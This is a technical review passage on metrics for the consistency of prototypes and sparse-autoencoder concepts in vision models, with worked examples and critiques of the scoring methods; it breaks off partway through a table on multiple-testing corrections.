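Huang and colleagues' network uses no part annotations in training, so its higher scores don't come from training on the annotations used to test it. Most of the improvement came from modest changes. A different similarity function, a loss that pushes a species' prototypes apart and new training settings raised ProtoPNet's score from 15.1% to 52.9% with a ResNet-34 backbone.

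Letting each prototype count only towards its own species brought the score to 67.5%. In ProtoPNet, a prototype for a chipping sparrow's wing also must not match the nearly identical wing of a field sparrow. Without this conflict, the prototype can match wings in general. A final loss, which keeps the layout of the deep feature map close to that of an early layer, brought the score to 70.6%.

For a given backbone, the more accurate networks generally had more consistent prototypes, and Huang and colleagues present this as evidence that accuracy and interpretability go together. But their other results show that a network can classify accurately using prototypes that match different parts in different pictures. With a backbone pre-trained on photographs of wild species, ProtoTree reached 82.2% accuracy, though only 16.4% of its prototypes were consistent. Combining five such networks raised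 accuracy to 87.2%, but consistency was still only 16.8%.

### The same part after adding noise

The stability score in the table measures perturbation stability. Software adds random noise to each test image, finds the peak again and checks whether the new box contains exactly the same parts:

stability = mean over prototypes and images of [parts before noise = parts after noise],

where the bracket is 1 if the two sets are equal and 0 otherwise. If a prototype keeps its set in 20 of 30 images, it contributes 0.67. Huang and colleagues also tried adversarial noise, designed to disturb the activation map, and found that it gave consistent results.

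ProtoPNet is much closer to the other networks in stability than in consistency. The two percentages measure different things, since one counts prototypes and the other averages over images, but the pattern makes sense. A prototype can match the wing in one photograph and the feet in the next, and still match those same parts after noise is added.

Requiring the two sets of parts to be identical creates two problems. First, if the peak moves by a few pixels and the box no longer includes the nape, the image counts as a failure, even if the beak and eye are still inside. Second, a box on open water contains no parts before or after the noise is added, so the two empty sets count as identical. A prototype that always matches water could therefore score 100% on stability yet never pass the consistency test. Reporting the share of empty boxes next to the score would expose such cases.

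### What the part score misses

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* criticizes this scoring method for using an arbitrary box size and a hard threshold, and for counting only annotated parts.

The box covers about a tenth of a 224 by 224 image. On a small bird, it can hold the beak, eye, crown and throat together. A prototype that peaks on the beak in half of the images and on the crown in the other half can pass because the eye is inside the box every time. On a bird that fills the frame, a prototype that always matches the belly can still fail because the single point that marks the belly is more than 36 pixels away. Repeating the test with several box sizes, scaled to the size of the bird, would show how much the result depends on box size.

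Under the threshold, a prototype with 24 of 30 passes just as one with 30 of 30 does, but one with 23 of 30 fails. Averaging the highest share over all prototypes avoids this. One prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo had a share of 0.97, which would count only as a pass under the threshold.

The restriction to annotated parts is harder to fix. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show SAE concepts for a ship's mast, the white stripe on a dog's face and the windows of a minivan. PartImageNet, a dataset of outlined object parts, has no separate labels for these. The concepts look consistent in a gallery but would fail a test based only on the labelled parts.

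A good prototype can also fail under this formula. The formula divides by all the test images, including those where the part isn't visible. If the legs are hidden in 8 of 30 images, a perfect leg prototype gets at most 22 / 30 = 0.73. CUB also lists the left and right wings as separate parts. Unless the software merges them, a prototype that always matches the nearer wing can fail because half of the birds face the other way.

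Finally, some prototypes may pass because most photographers centre the bird. A simple control is to apply the activation map from one image to another image of the same species and repeat the test. If the prototype still passes, its score comes from the composition of the photographs.

### Comparing the highlighted content

To do without annotations, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues let DINOv2 judge whether the highlighted content is similar. Their C²-score works in four steps.

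1. The small DINOv2 computes features for each image, and a second network enlarges the feature map to the resolution of the pixels. Software then subtracts the average feature of the whole dataset.
2. For each image I, software averages the features over all pixels, weighted by the concept's attribution map. This gives one vector e(I) that describes what the concept highlights.
3. It compares these vectors for every pair of different images:

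 consistency = Σ S(I) × S(J) × cos(e(I), e(J)),

 where S(I) is the share of the concept's total activation that falls on image I, and the sum counts each pair in both orders.
4. It averages the result over all concepts and subtracts the consistency of a random concept, which has a random attribution map on every image.

Subtracting the average feature removes a component that the enlarged features have in common. Without this step, a pixel on a broom showed some similarity to pixels in unrelated photographs.

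Suppose a concept is active on three images with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It highlights a beak in the first two and a twig in the third.

| Pair | Weight, both orders | Cosine | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 |
| First and third | 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.040 |
| Second and third | 2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.012 |
| Total | 0.62 | | 0.322 |

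The weights add up to 0.62 rather than 1 because the formula leaves out the pairs that match an image with itself. Even if all three cosines were 1, this concept could score no more than 0.62. With n equally active images the maximum is 1 − 1/n, which is 0.8 for five images, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Uneven activation lowers the maximum, to 0.19 if one of five images has 90% of the activation and the others share the rest equally.

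Neither the paper nor its appendix describes a correction. Dividing by the sum of the weights would solve the problem, and here it gives 0.322 / 0.62 = 0.52.

In practice, the penalty mainly affects rare concepts and is almost zero for a concept active on thousands of images. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used the top 5% of the images that activate a concept, with a minimum of ten where that many were available, and dropped concepts with fewer than five images.

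In the last block of a ResNet-50, the network's own channels scored 0.09 and SAE concepts scored 0.37. Channels are usually active on far more images than SAE latents are, so the missing correction probably makes this difference look slightly smaller than it is. On bird photographs, with a smaller ResNet, channels scored 0.32 and SAE concepts 0.58 in the last block, compared with 0.24 and 0.37 in the block before.

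The random baseline allows comparisons with methods that find separate concepts for each class. DINOv2 gives similar embeddings even to random regions from photographs of the same class, so the random concept scored 0.40 on average within a single class, compared with 0.0005 over all of ImageNet.

Even after subtraction, a perfect concept shared across classes can score almost 1.0, while a perfect class-specific one can score only 0.60, so the two settings aren't fully comparable. Dividing the difference by the remaining range, (consistency − baseline) / (1 − baseline), gives both a maximum of 1. A class-specific concept with a raw consistency of 0.60 would then score 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33 instead of 0.20.

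The score depends on the attribution map as well as the concept. If the map covers half the photograph, e(I) describes the scene rather than the beak. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used exact attributions for their own concepts but enlarged coefficient maps for CRAFT, an older method based on matrix factorisation, so the difference in scores may partly reflect the maps. Their comparison with channels isolates the concepts better because both sides use the same kind of attribution.

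Averaging over the map also hides some mixtures. If a concept highlights a beak and a twig in equal amounts in every image, e(I) is always the same blend of the two and the cosines are close to 1. The C²-score can therefore detect content that changes from image to image, but not a combination that stays the same.

### Comparing whole images

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, compare whole photographs instead of highlighted regions. Their MonoSemanticity score (MS) measures how similar the images are on which a concept is active. Software rescales the concept's activations so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then computes a weighted average over all pairs of different images:

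MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ,

where aₙ is the rescaled activation on image n and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity of the two images according to a separate encoder, usually DINOv2.

The printed formula divides by the number of pairs, N(N − 1), instead of the sum of the weights. The reported scores can't have been computed that way, because they go up to 1.00, which a sparse latent can reach only with the weighted average. For example, if the three images above are the only ones in a dataset of 50,000 that activate the concept, their rescaled activations are 1, 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted average is then (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.24 × 0.1) / 1.24 = 0.52, while the printed formula gives about 0.0000000005.

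The best score among CLIP's original neurons rounded to 0.01. The best SAE latents scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and dictionary size. Pach and colleagues conclude that SAEs separate concepts better than neurons do.

Part of this gap comes from the weights. An original neuron takes a positive or negative value on nearly every image. If its values range from −3 to 3, an ordinary image with an activation of 0 gets a rescaled value of 0.5. The thousands of ordinary images then outweigh the few strong ones, and the score approaches the average similarity of any two images. The worst neuron also scored 0.01, so the measure barely distinguished neurons from one another. A fairer comparison would keep the same number of top images for neurons and latents.

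The score is also unreliable for latents that are active on very few images. A latent active on just two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1.00, even if they are weak evidence of its meaning. The largest dictionaries have many chances to produce such a latent, and their best score was 1.00 at every layer. Dividing by the weights removes the penalty on rare concepts but leaves their scores noisy, so a minimum number of active images is still necessary.

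Pach and colleagues checked MS against the judgments of 71 people on Mechanical Turk, who answered 1,000 questions. Each question showed the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two neurons and asked which set looked more similar and focused on the same thing. The majority of three answers matched the neuron with the higher MS in 79% of cases, but this figure is calculated as if all differences in MS between 0 and 0.9 were equally common. People agreed with MS only 56% of the time when the scores differed by less than 0.1, barely better than chance, and more than 90% of the time when they differed by more than 0.5.

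SAE latents in the last layer had an average MS of about 0.2, with a standard deviation almost as large. Two latents picked at random will therefore often differ by 0.2 or less, and for differences that small, people agreed with the score roughly 55% to 70% of the time. MS can identify the clearest latents in a dictionary, but its ranking of the ordinary ones is weak evidence.

Ignoring where a latent is active makes some scores too high and others too low. A latent that is active on a dog's collar in one picture and a dog's ear in the next gets a high score because all the pictures show dogs. A latent that is always active on small red dots gets a low score if the dots appear on mushrooms, traffic lights and dresses. Comparing whole images may be the only option for latents without an activation map, but there is little reason to ignore the map when one exists.

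A high average score isn't enough for a dictionary either, because the dictionary may still explain little of the variation in CLIP's features. When Pach and colleagues allowed only one active latent per image, the average MS was 0.37, but the SAE explained just 31% of that variation. With 50 active latents, it explained 75%, but the average MS fell to 0.07.

### Comparing the sets of active latents

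The level of the MS score depends on which encoder compares the images. CLIP's original neurons averaged 0.0135 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model.

In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) trace such differences to anisotropy, the tendency of an encoder's vectors to point in similar directions whatever the image. In their tests on 100 categories of ImageNet photographs, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of two random images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 (another model trained on images and text), and 0.07 in DINOv3. The three models ranked in the same order by MS score.

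Subtracting the baseline and dividing by the remaining range removes much of the difference between judges. For one SAE on the last layer of CLIP, Pach and colleagues report an average score of 0.19 with DINOv2 as the judge and 0.61 with CLIP. After the adjustment, the averages are 0.18 and 0.25.

Filus and Pokuciński chose a more radical solution that needs no outside encoder. Their Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) describes each image by the set of SAE latents that are active on it, where "active" means above the latent's average activation in training. To score one latent, software draws up to 1,000 pairs of images on which it is active and averages

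shared latents / (shared latents + latents active on only one of the two images).

For example, a wing latent might be active on two pictures of birds. The latents for beaks and feathers are also active on both, while the latent for branches is active only on the first and the latent for water only on the second. The pictures share three of the five active latents, so this pair scores 3 / 5 = 0.6.

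For SAEs trained on DINOv3, MS and TMS ranked latents similarly, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings. For CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. Filus and Pokuciński take this as a sign that MS is less reliable with an anisotropic encoder. But TMS could be the less reliable score there, since we can't tell from the correlations which score is wrong.

A deletion test gives more independent evidence. Filus and Pokuciński trained a classifier on each SAE's latents, removed the latents most important for a class, and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. For CLIP's SAEs, the fall after removing four latents correlated at 0.86 with average TMS and 0.65 with average MS. For BLIP2, the correlation was stronger for MS (0.75) than for TMS (0.62), and for DINOv3 the two were almost equal.

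These correlations compare 18 SAEs that differ in how many latents can be active at once, and this number could affect both quantities. When fewer latents are active, each carries more information, so deleting one does more damage. Having fewer active latents also raises the minimum TMS. The latent under test is active on both images of every pair, so two images with ten active latents each score at least 1 / 19 = 0.053, even if they share no other active latent. With 64 active latents each, the minimum is 1 / 127 = 0.008. TMS is therefore safer for comparing latents within one SAE than for comparing SAEs of different sparsity.

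TMS also rewards constant context more than constant content. A beak latent that is active on gulls at sea and parrots in forests scores lower because the scenery changes. A latent that alternates between beaks and twigs can score high if all the images show birds in trees. Filus and Pokuciński acknowledge that latents can be active together for unhelpful reasons, and suggest checking how much the model's features vary among the active images. That check also compares whole images, so it wouldn't detect the alternation between beaks and twigs.

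### Including the weak activations

None of these measures fully tests the range of activation that the definition of coherence requires. The part score uses every test image of one species but ignores images of other species, which may activate the prototype weakly. The C²-score uses only the strongest 5%. MS includes every image but gives little weight to weak activations, and TMS drops activations below the training average.

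In the dog-and-rug concept, the 100 strongest images are dog faces and the other 900 are rugs. Suppose the cosine is 0.8 between two dog faces or two rugs, and 0 between a dog face and a rug. The top 5% are 50 dog faces, so the concept's consistency is close to 0.8, which would be an excellent result.

Using all 1,000 images helps less than one might expect, because the consistency score depends on both the content of the images and the strength of the activations. If the activations are equally strong, 82% of random pairs match (0.1² + 0.9²) and the consistency is 0.66. If the activations for dog faces are nine times as strong as those for rugs, each kind of content has half of the total weight and the consistency is 0.40.

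Comparing activation bands distinguishes the two. Software divides the active images into, say, ten bands and computes the average cosine similarity within each band and between every two bands. For this concept, the average is 0.8 within every band and 0 between the top band and any other. High values within bands and low values between them indicate that a concept's content changes with its activation strength. A coherent concept has similar values within and between bands. The calculation needs only the vectors e(I) for a sample of images from each band.

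Weak activations need their own attribution maps. When an activation is near zero, a small error in its map can change which content the map highlights, so a low coherence score in the weakest band is a reason to look at the images before concluding that the concept is incoherent.

### Testing the measures against annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, tested whether existing measures can distinguish a trained SAE from a meaningless one. They computed each measure for trained SAEs, an untrained SAE with random weights, and random activations. The images came from CUB and from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects.

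The average MS score barely changed between the three conditions on either dataset. A measure of how well the SAE preserves the neighbourhoods of the original features was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Klotz and colleagues note that MS was meant for single latents, so averaging it over a whole SAE goes beyond its intended use. Still, these results seriously weaken any claim that a high average shows training found meaningful concepts.

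This result seems to conflict with the large advantage of SAE latents over CLIP's neurons. A likely explanation is that an untrained SAE is sparse too. Each of its latents is a random direction in CLIP's feature space, active only on the images furthest along it. CLIP places similar images near one another, so even a random direction picks out images with something in common. Comparing a trained SAE with an untrained one therefore isolates the effect of training, which a comparison with dense neurons mixes with the effect of sparsity.

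Klotz and colleagues propose scores that use annotations. For each annotated attribute, such as "striped belly", software searches for the latent whose active images best match the images with that attribute, as measured by F1. Because an SAE may divide one attribute among several latents, the search can combine up to three of them and count the group as active if any member is. (The printed formula for the final score has the symbol for "and" where the algorithm uses "or".)

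Suppose 100 images show a striped belly. One latent is active on 50 images, 45 of them striped, so its F1 is 2 × 45 / (50 + 100) = 0.60. A second latent is active on 40 other images, 36 of them striped. Together, the two latents are active on 90 images, 81 of them striped, so their combined F1 is 2 × 81 / (90 + 100) = 0.85.

A search like this finds matches by luck, and it finds more in a larger dictionary. If a random latent has a 1% chance of reaching a given F1 value, the chance that at least one does is 72% among 128 latents and practically 100% among 4,096. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score that an untrained SAE reaches with the same search.

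A latent can also match an attribute because the two tend to occur together. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues had an image generator edit photographs so that only one thing changed. In one set, synCUB, a bird's plain breast becomes spotted, for instance, while its pose and background stay the same. In the other, synCOCO, an object such as an umbrella disappears from a scene. They checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. Their second score, TAPAScore, is

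TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem,

where Δadd is the average change in the latents matched to the added attribute, with 1 for switching on and −1 for switching off, and Δrem is the same for the removed attribute. If the "spotted" latents switch on in 4 of 10 pairs and the "plain" latents switch off in 3 of 10, with no other changes, the score is 0.4 − (−0.3) = 0.7.

Both the matching score and TAPAScore dropped clearly for untrained SAEs and random activations, with TAPAScore falling almost to zero. But the two scores don't always agree. For one common type of SAE on CUB, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, while TAPAScore peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. The additional matches were apparently with things that appear alongside the attributes.

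Across all the SAEs on synCUB, the two scores were positively correlated. On synCOCO, the correlation was close to zero when several latents could be combined and negative for single latents. A good match with annotations is therefore not enough to show that a latent responds to the attribute itself.

These benchmarks test whether an attribute is present in the image, not where the latent activates. A latent can pass both tests for "spotted breast" while activating most strongly on the sky. Like anything based on annotations, the benchmarks also give no credit to a consistent latent for something that nobody labelled. A low matching score therefore doesn't show that an SAE is incoherent, since it may have divided the images differently from the annotators.

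The same kind of control would strengthen the C²-score. Its random concept highlights random regions, so any method that responds to the features at all should beat it. An untrained SAE's latents, with their own attribution maps, would be much harder to beat because they also select similar-looking patches. If trained latents scored 0.37 and untrained ones 0.30, most of the consistency would come from the network's features rather than the SAE's dictionary.

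### When the judge has the same blind spots

A second model can only detect a difference that its own features represent. If DINOv2 gives two kinds of content almost the same vector, a concept that mixes them will look coherent. The risk is greatest when the second model resembles the model under test, because both are then likely to miss the same distinctions. TMS is the extreme case, since it scores the SAE using the SAE's own latents. If the encoder doesn't distinguish gulls from terns, the same latents will be active on both, and no score computed from those latents can reveal the mixture.

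A coherent concept can also get a low score. CLIP has a latent for Brazil, but DINOv2 may treat its images of a city, a flag and a pavement as unrelated and score the latent poorly. A judge trained on captions is more likely to detect the connection.

Comparing patches by their DINOv2 features can overstate a concept's coherence, because these features also encode a patch's position in the frame. Two patches from the same corner may have similar vectors even if one shows grass and the other a car door. A concept that activates in that corner regardless of what the image shows there could therefore get a positive score.

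Subtracting a separate average feature for each position should remove most of the effect. The average over the whole dataset doesn't help, because it is the same for every position. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe the limits of DINOv2 for different kinds of concepts as an open question.

There is some evidence that the choice of judge matters less for obvious differences. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with CLIP, agreement with people hardly changed. For pairs of neurons whose scores differed by 0.3 to 0.4, it was 81% with DINOv2 and 82% with CLIP. But the participants saw only strong images and chose between whole sets, so the study provides little evidence about finer distinctions, such as plain and spotted breasts.

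The synCUB image pairs from Klotz and colleagues, which show the same bird with one attribute changed, could test a judge such as DINOv2. A researcher can measure how similar DINOv2's breast features are between a plain-breasted bird and its spotted edit, then compare that with the similarity between two unedited birds with plain breasts. If the edited pair is just as similar, DINOv2's features don't distinguish plain breasts from spotted ones, and a high C²-score for a "plain breast" concept doesn't rule out that the concept is also active on spotted breasts. The researcher then needs another judge, or a person looking at the gallery, to check for that.

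## Drifting activations: causes and rules for flagging them

A content consistency score covers a whole set of images, so when it is low, a researcher needs to find out which images lowered it and why. A concept's usual content is what its activation lands on in most images. The activation drifts in an image if it lands on something else. The drift rate is the share of images with drift among those in which the concept is active.

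An activation has drifted when it lands on something other than the concept's usual content, regardless of where it is in the frame. A "beak" activation can follow beaks around the frame without drifting, but it has drifted if it lands on a twig, even in the same grid cell as before. This definition only works if the concept has usual content to drift from. If a concept lands equally often on wings, bellies and feet, its drift rate is at least two-thirds whichever part the researcher picks as the usual one.

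### When the concept isn't in the image

Every activation map has a maximum, even if the image doesn't contain the concept. The review *This looks like what?* (2025) explains that part-prototype networks pass on only the highest similarity for each prototype. ProtoPNet's similarity is above zero at any distance, so a beak prototype has a best match even in a picture of a car. An SAE latent can be zero everywhere, in which case all positions tie and NumPy returns the first one. Unless the researcher drops these all-zero images, their peaks will be recorded in the top left corner.

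Suppose a prototype is tested on 40 images, 30 of which show a beak. It peaks on the beak in 29 of those 30 and at an arbitrary place in each of the 10 images without a beak. The drift rate is 11/40 (28%) over all images, but 1/30 (3%) over the images with a beak.

A low maximum activation is the usual sign that a concept is absent from an image. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) notes that ProtoPNet and ProtoTree show a matching patch only if its score is above a threshold. The consistency score of Huang and colleagues has no threshold and places a box in every test image. One way to set a threshold is to compute the concept's maximum activation on each of a set of images known not to contain it, then take the 99th percentile of those maxima.

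A high maximum can also come from a map that is high everywhere, and then the peak's position means little. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, which introduced ProtoPool in 2021, raises this problem and proposes focal similarity, which subtracts the map's mean from its maximum. The 4 by 4 map from the first section scores 5.0 − 1.0 = 4.0, while a map with 5.0 at every position scores 0.

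Tests that use only images that contain the concept can't reveal this problem. For example, *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) ranks all positions by their similarity to a prototype and records the rank of the position inside the concept's labelled box. Most prototypes had a rank of one, but the test covered only concepts that were in the image.

*What is Missing?* (2026) describes neurons that are active because something is missing. The missing thing has no location in the image, so such a neuron's activation may peak on different content each time even though its meaning is consistent.

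### Weak activations and hidden parts

When an activation is weak, several positions may have almost the same value, and a little noise can decide which is highest. If this is the cause of the drift, the drift rate is high in the lowest activation bands, and adding faint noise to the image makes the peak jump.

But weak activations aren't always noise. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divided each unit's activations into ranges and searched for labels that describe each range. In some layers, high activations covered an object and low activations covered its surroundings. So as a unit's activation weakens, the region it covers can shift in a regular way, such as from a building to the sky around it.

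The same study inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand. About 85% responded to unrelated content somewhere in their activation range. Earlier work by Mu and Andreas looked only at the highest activations and found 31%. Including weak activations will therefore make many more concepts look unstable.

Comparing a trained network with one that has random weights helps to identify weak activations that mean little. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), many units shared labels for some activation ranges, typically colours and backgrounds such as "sky or blue". Untrained networks produced these labels too, so training hadn't specialised those ranges. However, masking the highest activations changed the network's predictions about as much as masking lower ranges did, so discarding all weak activations would be wrong.

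Hidden parts also cause drift. If a bird faces away from the camera, a beak prototype will activate on the next best match, perhaps a wing tip. The drifted images then share a pose or an obstruction, and drift mostly disappears when the researcher counts only images in which the part is visible. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* takes this approach and doesn't penalise prototypes for parts that are out of view.

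A weak activation on the wing tip is an ordinary failure to find a beak, but a strong one suggests that the network infers the beak from something else. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) shows bird concepts that a network correctly predicted as present although they weren't visible in the photograph, so the evidence for them must have come from elsewhere in the image.

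### Two contents or a correlated cue

If a concept mixes two kinds of content, the drifted images activate it strongly and resemble one another. In the dog-and-rug concept, for example, the dog faces count as the drift because rugs make up most of the active images. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows similar mixtures in PIP-Net, a prototype network trained to assign each patch to exactly one prototype. Some of its prototypes cover visibly different things in different images, possibly because patches without a good match are still pushed toward some prototype.

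A concept can also respond to a cue that usually accompanies the content it is named for. For example, a "beak" concept that relies on branches may activate on beaks in most photographs, because most of the birds are perched, but on bare branches when there is no bird. Strong activations wherever the cue appears without the beak are a sign of this problem. If the two always appear together, the concept doesn't drift, so no rule for flagging drift will catch the problem.

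Attribution maps can hint at which cue the network uses for a concept. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), the map for a wing concept covered the entire bird, and several attribution methods produced maps for leg colour that missed the leg. The paper cautions that these methods may be poorly suited to concept bottleneck models, so the maps don't prove which cue is used.

### One vector for each image

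To see whether the drifted images form a group, a researcher needs a description of the concept in each image. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) gets this description by fitting a separate concept vector, called a local concept embedding (LoCE), to each image.

1. A person outlines the object, such as a car, in the image.
2. Software adds up the channels of a layer's feature map, with one weight per channel. All weights start at zero.
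3. It enlarges the sum to 100 by 100 positions, squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1, and compares the result with the outline.
4. It adjusts the weights 50 times to improve the match. The final weights are the LoCE.

The loss gives each object pixel a weight of α and each background pixel a weight of 1 − α, where α is the background's share of the image. If a car covers 500 of the 10,000 positions, α is 0.95. The car's total weight is then 500 × 0.95 = 475, the same as the background's, 9,500 × 0.05. (The printed formula increases as the match improves, so it needs a minus sign before anyone minimises it.)

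A vector fitted to many images would average out small groups. If 10 of 100 car images show distant cars and someone fits a vector to 10 images drawn at random from the 100, the chance that at least seven of those 10 show distant cars is less than one in a million.

Mikriukov and colleagues computed LoCEs for six networks, using 3,212 outlined regions from 19 COCO categories, images from PASCAL VOC (a smaller collection of everyday scenes), and 165 pictures of capybaras. They grouped the vectors in two ways. The first was hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups. The second was to compress the vectors to two dimensions and fit a mixture of Gaussians, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. For many categories, it took more than one cloud to describe the vectors.

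In the two object detectors, cars split into near, middle-distance and distant groups. The four classifiers had only the near and middle-distance groups, probably because their training images mostly show one large object. People split partly by activity, such as tennis or surfing.

Clustering vectors from all categories together showed how much the categories overlap. Purity is the share of vectors that belong to the most common category in their cluster. The highest purity on COCO was 0.61, in the last layer of the transformer SWIN, so 39% of the vectors were in a cluster where another category was the most common. In the last encoder layer of the detector DETR, purity was 0.22. Cars, trucks and buses often shared clusters, partly because some vehicles had two labels and partly because "truck" covers everything from vans to semi-trailers.

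Mikriukov and colleagues looked for odd images by summing each LoCE's distances to all others in its category and ranking the images by this sum. The highest-ranked images included a capybara with only its contour marked, a person of whom only a hand was visible, and animals in unusual or crowded scenes. The network caused only some of these outliers, since the capybara was marked incorrectly.

The summed distance doesn't distinguish small groups from isolated images. Suppose there are 90 near cars, 10 distant cars and one odd image. Vectors in the same group are 1 apart, vectors in different groups are 5 apart, and the odd image's vector is 4 from every other vector.

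| Image | Summed distance | Distance to nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Near car | 89 × 1 + 10 × 5 + 4 = 143 | 1 |
| Distant car | 9 × 1 + 90 × 5 + 4 = 463 | 1 |
| Odd image | 100 × 4 = 400 | 4 |

All ten distant cars rank above the odd image, although they form a consistent group. The distance to the nearest neighbour correctly identifies the odd image. Mikriukov and colleagues also suggest flagging images that fit none of the Gaussian clouds well, but they didn't test this.

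Some of the distance between LoCEs comes from the fitting. With noise of 1% of the pixel range, the vectors in the standard vision transformer still correlated at 0.99 or higher with those from the clean images, but in SWIN's last layer the correlation fell to 0.79. With 10% noise, the correlation was 0.79 to 0.85 in the standard vision transformer and 0.47 in SWIN's last layer. Comparing each image with a slightly noisy copy of itself therefore gives a minimum distance, and any smaller difference between images is meaningless.

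Fits can also fail completely. In SWIN's first tested layer, 97% of the vectors didn't match the outline at all, while DETR's failure rate was at most 1.2% in every layer. Failed fits should be dropped before anyone looks for outliers.

LoCEs also have two limits as a test for drift. Each vector separates an object from its own background, so the same car on grass and on tarmac can get different vectors. Because the method starts from a human-drawn outline, it shows how a layer represents cars, not where an existing latent is active. For a latent, the attribution-weighted feature vectors from the C²-score are a better starting point, and they can be clustered and compared by distance in the same way.

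### Rules for flagging

There is no agreed threshold for drift and no standard rule. Four kinds of rule are available, and each has a weakness.

| Rule | What it flags | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images outside the main part | Concepts above a fixed drift rate, such as 20% | Needs part labels, and the cut-off is arbitrary |
| Distance from the group's centre | Single images | Flags every member of a small group |
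| More than one cluster | Concepts with separate groups of images | Also flags harmless groups, such as near and distant cars |
| Score no better than a random map | Concepts without any measurable consistency | Misses concepts that are consistent only some of the time |

The 20% limit corresponds to the 80% bar in the consistency score. Researchers still use that protocol for prototypes. *OPAL* (2026) reports a consistency of 50.5% under it and warns against generalising from a single benchmark. Widespread use makes results comparable, but doesn't show that 80% is the right bar. That depends on the application, since a tool for sorting holiday photographs can tolerate more drift than one that marks tumours.

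A distance rule also needs a cut-off. If a researcher flags the 5% of images furthest from the centre, 5% will be flagged even when the concept is perfectly coherent. A cut-off based on noisy copies or on a second set of images avoids this. Even then, the network that computes the features may give similar features to images that look different. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) gives an example in which a prototype and its matched patch look nothing alike.

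*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) applies a related distance rule to whole predictions. It represents each image by how much each concept contributed to the prediction, then fits a mixture of Gaussians to these contributions for each class. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) uses the method to label new predictions as ordinary or outliers in flood mapping and car detection. The method can flag an image with an unusual mix of concepts, but not one where the "beak" concept activates on a twig and contributes its usual amount, because the contributions stay the same.

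To compare the real activation maps with random ones, software shuffles the maps among the images many times and computes the consistency each time. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles at least as consistent as the real maps) / (1 + the number of shuffles). A low p-value only rules out pure chance. A prototype that lands on the beak in 40% of images can easily get a low p-value if shuffled maps land there in 15%, even though it drifts in the other 60%.

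### Thirty images and a bar of 80%

CUB has about 30 test images per species, so a prototype needs 24 matches to pass the 80% threshold. With so few images, a prototype can often pass or fail by chance. One with a true match rate of 75% passes 35% of the time, and one with a true match rate of 85% fails 15% of the time.

More images reduce both errors. The last column shows the 95% interval (computed by Wilson's method) for a prototype that scores exactly 80%.

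| Images | Passes at a true rate of 75% | Fails at a true rate of 85% | Interval for an observed 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35% | 15% | 63–90% |
| 100 | 15% | 7% | 71–87% |
| 300 | 2.5% | 0.8% | 75–84% |

With an interval, a researcher can pass a prototype if the whole interval is above 80%, flag it if the whole interval is below 80%, and otherwise leave it undecided. For 30 images, a prototype passes with 29 or 30 matches, is undecided with 20 to 28, and is flagged with 19 or fewer.

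The prototype whose activation moved between a cuckoo's wing, belly and feet is a clear case of drift. Huang and colleagues give its highest share as 0.33 in one place and 0.13 in another, but even the higher figure, taken as 10 matches out of 30, gives an interval of only 19% to 51%.

The consistency score takes the best of 15 parts, so a concept can more easily pass by luck. If the beak and the eye each had a true rate of 75% and their errors were independent, at least one would pass 58% of the time. In practice the two parts often share a box, so the chance is somewhere between 35%, the chance for one part alone, and 58%.

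Averaging over a network's prototypes doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a network has ten prototypes for each of CUB's 200 species. If all 2,000 have a true rate of 75%, about 700 will pass and the network will score 35%. If the true rate were 85% instead, the network would score 85%. A 10-point difference in the true rate thus becomes a 50-point difference in the score. With new test images, a different set of prototypes would pass.

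### Testing thousands of concepts

An SAE can have 10,000 latents or more, and testing each one separately produces many false alarms. Suppose the activations of 9,000 latents fall on their usual content in exactly 80% of images, and those of another 1,000 do so in 50%. A researcher checks 30 images per latent and computes the p-value, which is the probability of finding the usual content in that few images or fewer if the true rate were 80%.

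The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a concept needs a p-value below 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false alarms among all flagged concepts. As *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes it, software sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest k for which

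pₖ ≤ kα / m,

where α is the chosen rate. It then flags the k concepts with the lowest p-values. The table gives the expected results for α = 0.05.

| Correction | Flags a concept with at most | Flagged among the 1,000 at 50% | Flagged among the 9,000 at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 of 30 matches | 951 | 231 |
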